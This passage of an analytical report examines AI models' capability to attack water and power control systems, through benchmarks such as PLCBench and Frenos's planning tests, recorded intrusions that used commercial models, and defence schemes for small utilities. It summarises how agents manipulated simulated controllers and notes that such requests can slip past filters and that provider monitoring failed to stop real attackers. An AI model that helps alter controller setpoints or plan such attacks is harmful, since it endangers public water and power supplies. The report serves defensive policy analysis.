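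GPT-5.5 did much better at this than the other models, succeeding in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once with every combination of controller and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT-5.5 had got stuck among the office computers in "Cooling Tower", but that failure did not indicate how skilled it was with controllers.

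In the comparison, one frontier model did far better than the open-weight models available at the time, but most of the closed models did not. Sonnet 5, for example, did slightly worse than the open-weight Kimi K2.7. GPT-5.5 was also an ordinary commercial model, not one reserved for vetted defenders. A request to adjust a controller can look like normal engineering work, so it may be harder for filters to detect than a request for an exploit.

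More information about the plant helped the agents. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed process readings. Among agents that changed a relevant value, the share that then held the harmful state rose from 44% to 64%. An attacker who has already stolen such information would probably gain a similar advantage. Dragos has evidence of groups collecting it. ProcessOnline's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that one group, which Dragos calls KAMACITE, spent 2025 mapping control loops across US infrastructure. A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and the equipment the controller adjusts, such as a tank's level gauge and its pump.

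Unfamiliar equipment offered only weak protection. When the researchers replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and maintained the harmful state in 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend restricting who can connect to controllers and separating permission to view readings from permission to change settings. They also recommend safety systems that an intruder cannot alter through the same controller, because the plants' protective logic guarded against extreme readings but not against every harmful state.

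These results do not show that GPT-5.5 could flood a town, because the plants were simulated, no operator was there to intervene, and the agents started with a connection that a well-run utility would not give an outsider. Thirty seconds in a harmful state may also do little damage to a large water tank.

An experiment by the security firm Forescout shows how much harder it is to take over a controller completely. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit from one model of industrial controller to another. Claude needed significant human guidance, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the final stage cost more than $500 in AI time and that an attempt to extend the exploit left the controller permanently unusable.

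Forescout concluded that such attacks are possible but "not as easy as it sounds", and that attackers would probably prefer easier methods. The two experiments are compatible because Forescout's researchers wanted to run their own code on the controller, whereas the agents in *PLCBench* only changed values that the controller was designed to accept. An attacker who can change those values may not need an exploit.

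TechRadar notes that Forescout's argument about cost does not apply to states, which could easily pay $500 and buy several controllers to practise on. A saboteur might also be content with the accident, since it wrecked the controller, but an attacker who wanted the water pressure to fall at a chosen hour would have lost the means of doing it.

*CritBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 81 tasks in digital substations, where computers control the switching of electricity. The easier tasks mostly involve finding and collecting information, while those that affect the physical process are among the harder ones. The pattern was the same in *PLCBench*, where many more agents read the controller's data than controlled the plant.

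### What Frenos found about attack plans

In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, published a study of how well 10 AI models could plan attacks on such systems. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 in which a model had to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Frenos did not name the models, but Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports these success rates:

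| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best performers | About 90% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The three best performers must have been closed models, since the strongest open-weight model scored only 36.2%. In October, the best closed models therefore did far better on this task than any model an attacker could download.

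But the label "frontier" was a poor guide to how dangerous a model was. Three models with that label did much worse than the leaders and no better than an open-weight model. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250. With that many, the open-weight model's small lead over the best of these three could easily be chance, but the difference between 36.2% and 90% could not.

The spread may be so wide because some models refused more of the requests, had less knowledge of industrial equipment, or worked badly with Frenos's harness. The reason matters because a refusal protects a utility only until someone gets round it, while a lack of industrial knowledge takes longer to overcome.

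Because the models are unnamed, readers also cannot tell who could use the three best ones, which matters most for early access. If only vetted defenders could use them, the restriction kept a valuable skill from attackers. If anyone could subscribe to them, restricting other models made little difference to this kind of planning. A government that restricted models by their general ability could restrict some weaker planners and miss a stronger one.

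Frenos tested attack plans without carrying them out. In practice, an alert operator, an undocumented safety device or a pump that responds more slowly than expected could make a plan fail. In *PLCBench*, 62 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value still failed, so a 90% success rate on paper could be much lower in a real plant.

Frenos also profits from concern about attacks on industrial systems, which is a reason to discount the top scores, as is the lack of real execution. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one might have given the models "more of an edge", which suggests that the weaker models could improve quickly.

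Planning skill is useful to defenders too. Many operators avoid testing live industrial equipment because it can interrupt an essential service. A water company could instead give a model a description of its network, ask which routes an attacker would likely take to its pumps, and close those routes without sending any commands to the pumps. A model far ahead of open-weight models would be valuable for this, provided the company can tell realistic routes from invented ones.

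Attackers have to carry out their plans, and even a failed attempt can do harm. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands. An inexperienced criminal with an AI model might therefore stop a pump by accident.

### Recorded attacks on water and power

The clearest case of AI in an attack on a utility began before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico and then tried to attack its industrial systems. Dragos found that they used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help plan and conduct the campaign, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

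The documented harm is the compromise of the office network. Dragos describes the move against the industrial systems as an attempt, which matches tests from that period, when models were much better at attacking office networks than industrial systems. The attackers did not need a restricted model. They used closed models, and the developers' monitoring did not stop them before they had seriously compromised the office network. That counts against Saxe's expectation that monitoring would keep attackers off closed models.

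The suspected Iranian attacks on American water systems affected far more operators but needed less skill. Since at least March 2026, US agencies had been tracking a group they believed was linked to Iran. It targeted controllers in water systems, energy systems and government facilities. Help Net Security reports that the group needed no exploit, because the controllers were exposed to the internet and accepted its connections.

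The intruders copied project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, and altered the data on operators' screens. False readings are dangerous in themselves because an operator has no reason to stop a pump if the screen shows that an overflowing tank is half full.

By early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that officials suspected were Iranian (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The states were still dealing with them at the end of the month (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*). *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026), a commentary on the attacks, says that about 80% of US water systems lack basic security practices and that the attackers exploited this weakness.

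These accounts contain no evidence that the intruders used AI, and their method did not require it. This supports the sceptics' argument about old weaknesses.

AI did have a confirmed part in the activity against Siemens controllers that US agencies described on 19 August. The attackers disguised their AI-written scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and looked for controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies judged that the purpose was probably long-term reconnaissance and preparation for a later attack, so the activity had not yet caused physical damage. They did not attribute it to anyone, so it does not show that the suspected Iranian intruders used AI.

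The agencies said that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such tools. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, went further, telling Greig that the reconnaissance was the first half of an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". *PLCBench* supports this only for the best model. Once GPT-5.5 had changed a relevant value, it held the harmful state in 38 of 40 runs, while the other four models did so in 37 of 97.

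Human attackers had already gone beyond reconnaissance in December 2025, when they hit small generating sites spread across Poland. Dragos attributes the attack to a group called ELECTRUM and describes deliberate attempts to affect operations, according to ProcessOnline. Zhou and colleagues cite a report by CERT Polska, the Polish cyber emergency team, of destructive activity against both office systems and industrial devices.

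The attackers in Poland struck more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and nobody has shown that they needed a frontier model. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* presents Dragos's findings for 2025 as evidence that the gap between gaining access to a system and causing physical effects is shrinking. If so, it began to shrink because skilled groups studied industrial equipment. AI may now let less skilled groups do some of the same work.

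AI helped intruders inside an office network in Monterrey and helped unknown attackers write tools for Siemens controllers, but none of the individual cases shows that AI caused physical damage to a power or water system. They support a narrower claim than Axios's August headline, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Investigators may also miss AI's part in an attack, because a script written by a model can look much like one written by a person.

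Criminals can do a lot of harm without accessing an industrial controller. Dragos considers ransomware the most disruptive threat to industrial organisations. According to SecurityBrief, Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups attacking these organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024, and 3,300 affected organisations, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers.

Ransomware is the threat that better models could most directly worsen, because gangs mainly need to attack office networks, and the models already excel at that. The distinction between office and plant computers is also less clear than it seems. Dragos found that companies sometimes record engineering workstations and control screens as ordinary office computers. When a gang locks one of these machines, staff may lose control of the plant, even if the gang does not know what the plant does.

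### Transport

There is little evidence on transport. *PLCBench* used tanks and heaters, and *CritBench* used substations, so neither shows what a model could do to rail signals. The best-documented attacks on industrial equipment in 2025 and 2026 involved water and energy. Lumen found rail organisations among Volt Typhoon's victims, but having access to a railway's network is not the same as being able to control its trains.

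A railway also has protections that a water tank lacks. To cause a collision, an attacker who could change one setting would still have to defeat the signalling logic that keeps trains apart. Stopping the trains might be easier, since signalling systems generally halt traffic when something fails. Nobody has published a test that compares the two.

Transport companies also depend on ordinary office computers for tickets, timetables, crew rosters and cargo records. AISI's office ranges are more relevant to those systems than any of the industrial tests. The evidence so far supports concern about AI-assisted disruption of transport services much more than predictions of AI-caused crashes.

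## Whether AI help reaches small and poorly funded operators

Cybersecurity Dive reported that suspected Iranian attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 locked many operators out of their networks, and that several places temporarily lost water. Access to a frontier model would probably have done little to prevent this, because the operators' controllers were exposed to the internet and many small utilities have no security staff to act on a model's advice.

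Between late August and early October, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a plan to use AI tools to protect essential services.

### Three schemes

The White House's scheme, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on 31 August as a six-month pilot. In *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, Sabin (2026) lists 13 companies giving water utilities free services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, runs the pilot. In its announcement, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), the agency promises security assessments and hands-on help with repairs. Of the three schemes, this one comes closest to what a small utility needs, because the companies supply people as well as software.

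Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants. Texas Cyber Command did not announce how many would take part, and no results have appeared. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants to use the pilot as a model for other states by finding "a specific, concrete solution and then scale off of that" (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*). Other states will need to know at least how many utilities the companies assessed and how many of the weaknesses they found were gone six months later.

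OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced on 3 September, has the largest headline figure, $1 billion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that this is credit for OpenAI products, so a utility cannot spend it on a firewall or an electrician. OpenAI wants customers to use the credit within six months, so a waterworks whose board takes four months to approve the arrangement would have two months left to use it.

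OpenAI reports having delivered much less to water utilities. After the July attacks, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit, access and technical help, at most a thousandth of the later pledge. According to OpenAI, teams used this help to review code and settings and to develop and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running.

OpenAI has met utilities whose combined customers make up more than half of the US population. But a programme could reach most of the population without helping any small water systems, because about 5,000 large and medium-sized systems serve most Americans, while some 45,000 small ones serve 3,300 people or fewer each.

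One part of the scheme is aimed at smaller organisations. The Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit that supports state and local governments, is running a six-month pilot with OpenAI for public bodies of different sizes, including water utilities. Participants get training and hands-on help. The organisers promise to publish guidance based on what they learn, but have not said how many bodies will take part.

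Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October, gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to 11 companies, which then find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Most utilities receive nothing from the program directly. The partners include Dragos and the controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). The program partly addresses the complaint of industrial suppliers who, Nextgov/FCW reported in May, resented being left out of the first Glasswing group.

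Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not say whether partners get the models free or who pays for the computing. If the partners pay, they may pass the cost on to the utilities. How the partners will test repairs without interrupting services is also unclear. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to find out what works, and has not published the number of utilities involved.

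| Scheme | Promised | Reported as delivered | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | Six months of free services from 13 companies | No figures | The companies, with the utility's staff |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in credit, plus training and support | Code reviews and fixes after the July attacks, from an earlier offer of up to $1 million | Mostly the utility's own staff or its security supplier |
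| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Models, engineers and threat research for 11 companies | Several partners already use Claude to fix flaws | The partner companies |

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

### One waterworks, from the offer to the repair

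Those limits are easiest to see at a single plant. A hypothetical waterworks serves 3,000 people and has two operators and an IT contractor who visits one day a month. Its pump controller dates from 2012 and connects to the internet through a mobile modem so whoever is on call can check the water level from home. In this example, OpenAI offers the waterworks free use of a model.

The operators must first prove who they are and get the town's permission to send details of its network to an outside company. They then find that nobody has an up-to-date plan of the network. By the time the contractor has spent a visit drawing one, a month has passed.

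The model reads the plan and the controller's settings within an hour and lists 40 possible weaknesses. Neither operator can tell which ones matter. The contractor needs two more visits to check them and concludes that three are urgent: the modem exposes the controller to the internet, the controller still has its factory password, and its software contains a known flaw.

Changing the password takes an afternoon once the contractor has checked that no other equipment depends on the old one. Unplugging the modem takes a minute, but then the operator on call has to drive to the tank at night to read the level. The waterworks has not budgeted for a safer remote connection to replace the modem.

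The software flaw is the hardest to deal with. Suppose the manufacturer still offers a patch, but will stop supporting the controller unless its own engineer installs it, and the engineer isn't available for six weeks. The pump must stop for two hours during installation, which is harmless because the tank holds 18 hours' supply. But if the controller fails to restart and the manufacturer needs two days to send a new one, the town runs out of water. The operators sensibly refuse to install the patch until they have a spare controller or can run the pump by hand.

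A spare controller, a firewall and the engineer's time might together cost $30,000. For a utility with 1,200 connections, that is $25 for each household or business. A utility with 400,000 connections could do the same work for less than eight cents each. Most of these costs hardly depend on the number of customers, so a small utility can be poorly protected even if its managers are as careful as those at a large one.

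In this example, the model finished its work on the first day, but the plant remained exposed for months. Watershed's companies could shorten the delay by sorting the findings and helping with the repairs. Anthropic's programme might help if Rockwell made the controller, since a manufacturer can approve its own patch. OpenAI's credit would help least, because the waterworks already had enough model time. None of the three is known to pay for a spare controller.

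### Protecting equipment that cannot be patched

If the manufacturer had stopped issuing patches, the waterworks would have to protect the controller in other ways. These fall into four groups, and none requires knowing which flaws the controller has.

Disconnecting a controller from the internet prevents attackers from finding it by scanning. After the July attacks, CISA and the EPA, the federal environment agency, advised water utilities to disconnect operational technology where feasible. Operators who need remote access can put a separate login system in front of the controller or limit remote users to viewing. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) recommends that systems unable to require a second proof of identity accept connections only from approved addresses. An engineer's infected laptop can still compromise a disconnected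 controller, and a forgotten modem can leave the controller reachable from outside.

A firewall can separate the office network from the pump controls, letting water-level readings out while blocking commands from coming in. An intruder who has taken over the billing computer then needs another way to reach the controller. Every exception weakens this protection, so if office computers are allowed to change pump settings, for example, an intruder who controls one of them probably can too.

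**Watching for intruders.** A pump controller usually exchanges the same few messages with the same machines every day, so a connection from a new machine stands out far more than it would in an office. The difficulty is having someone available to respond overnight. After the July attacks, the National Rural Water Association started a programme with five security firms that monitor customers' networks. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that they agreed to share information about threats and patches.

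If staff can start and stop a pump by hand at its motor and read the tank level on a gauge that does not depend on the controller, they can keep supplying water after an intruder has locked them out of the controller. This works even if the attacker uses an unknown flaw or has the best model available. But two people cannot run a dozen sites by hand for a week, and they need to practise before an emergency. Manual control also does not prevent harm that happens before anyone notices, such as an overdose of a treatment chemical. Preventing that calls for a separate device that limits the dose.

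Manual operation also makes patching easier. Once the imaginary waterworks can run its pump without the controller, a failed update no longer threatens the water supply, so the operators can let the engineer install the patch.

### Basic protection without a model, or a model without basic protection

Two utilities might have identical old controllers. The first has taken all four measures and has no frontier model. The second has an excellent model, but its controller is still connected to the internet and its staff cannot run the pump by hand.

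The first utility is almost certainly safer. Peterson says most industrial protocols accept commands from anyone who can reach the controller. If that is true of the second utility's controller, the utility could patch every flaw its model finds and still lose control of the pump.

In a rough calculation, an attacker who completes each step half the time gets through all three, from the office network to the pumps, in one attempt out of eight. If the first utility's staff can restore the supply by hand four times out of five, each attempt has a 2.5% chance (0.5³ × 0.2) of causing a long outage. At the second utility, the attacker has to complete only the last step and nobody can intervene, so the chance is 50%.

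AI models that are better at attacking narrow the gap between the two utilities. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the first utility's risk rises to about 15% and the second's to 90%. Almost all of the first utility's remaining advantage then comes from manual operation, because the barriers between networks stop only about one attack in five. The percentages are invented, but the results from Zero Energy and from Booz Allen's lab give some reason to expect a shift in this direction.

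The comparison slightly understates the model's value. Its output might have included advice to disconnect the second utility's controller, which would have helped the utility a lot if staff had followed it. A model can also help the first utility find a forgotten modem by comparing its network plan with its traffic records. But official guidance already recommends disconnection, and an ordinary internet scan can find many exposed controllers for far less than a frontier model costs.

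Texas has thousands of water systems, enough for a randomised trial of whether a frontier model helps utilities protect themselves. The organisers of Watershed could give one randomly chosen group of volunteer utilities hands-on help with basic protection and another group the same help plus a frontier model. Security testers who did not know which utilities had the model could then try to break into both groups' systems. Comparing the results would show how much protection the model adds.

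### The case for public money and hands-on help

Supporters of public funding argue that small utilities will not buy this protection themselves. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects power plants and water utilities to adopt better security slowly because they often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". CSIS wants Congress to pay for repairs in such sectors and the government to provide specialists for old industrial systems, many of which need custom work. CSIS is enthusiastic about AI-enabled defence but acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilots.

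Another argument for public funding is that a town pays the full cost of securing its waterworks but gets only part of the benefit if a hospital or military base depends on the same water. Volt Typhoon chose some of its small victims because of such connections. A town council has little reason to raise water bills to protect a base, but the national government does have reason to pay for that protection.

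Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky propose a five-part federal plan for water that combines stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. They call existing efforts such as the Texas pilot well intentioned but think they don't address the underlying causes. One cause is the EPA's limited legal power to require better cybersecurity. In 2023 it tried to do so under existing rules, but dropped the attempt after legal challenges and opposition from the water sector. It can still require risk assessments and emergency plans from many systems, and can act in an emergency, but it has no authority over many of the smallest systems.

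A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. If the money were divided equally among about 50,000 water systems, each would get $12,000 a year, and one year's share would not cover the work in the example above. Limiting it to the 5,000 or so large and medium-sized systems would give each about $120,000 a year and protect most of the population, but small systems would have to depend on help from elsewhere.

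Public programmes also have drawbacks. Greig describes federal efforts to improve utilities' cybersecurity as stagnant, which has left states to write their own rules. If a standard came without funding, a two-person waterworks would have more paperwork but no new money to replace its old controller.

### The case for leaving the work to suppliers

Security suppliers and equipment makers already know the equipment and can start without waiting for Congress. An engineer who works out how to isolate one model of controller can repeat the job in every town that uses it. Dragos says Glasswing adds a new tool to more than a decade of industrial research and incident response and is "not a substitute for it". In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to build the model into partners' security tools, much as OpenAI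 does. That could mean a waterworks doesn't have to interpret 40 findings itself.

The most practical supplier-led scheme hardly relies on frontier models. In October, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, launched the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation with $10 million and no government involvement. It will give up to 500 utilities monitoring tools, help installing them, and training, with no time limit on the help. Any American water, wastewater, electricity or gas utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply. The founders say 97% of utilities qualify.

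That comes to $20,000 for each utility, close to what the example suggests a small plant needs, though some of it will come as the founders' own products. But even if all 500 places went to water systems, they would cover only about 1% of them. Extending the offer to all 45,000 small water systems at the same price would cost $900 million. That is a little less than OpenAI's pledge, or a year and a half of the proposed Senate funding. The proposed sums are therefore roughly large enough, but most of the money either depends on a bill that has not become law or is credit that can buy only one company's products.

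Suppliers may also run short of specialists. Dragos is part of Watershed, Anthropic's programme and the new foundation, so all three partly rely on the same people. If every small water system needed five days of an engineer's time, the total would be 225,000 days, or a year's work for more than 1,100 engineers. More model access could reduce the hours engineers spend on analysis, but someone would still have to visit each site, and training local staff also takes time.

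It would probably work better if the government paid suppliers to do the work and chose utilities by risk, instead of waiting for the best-organised ones to apply. CSIS recommends something similar, a coalition of companies that the government encourages and partly funds. It also expects that pressure will be needed, and the lack of pressure is the main weakness of purely voluntary schemes. A waterworks with no security staff may never see the offer, and neither Texas Cyber Command's pilot nor a supplier's free place helps a utility that doesn't reply.
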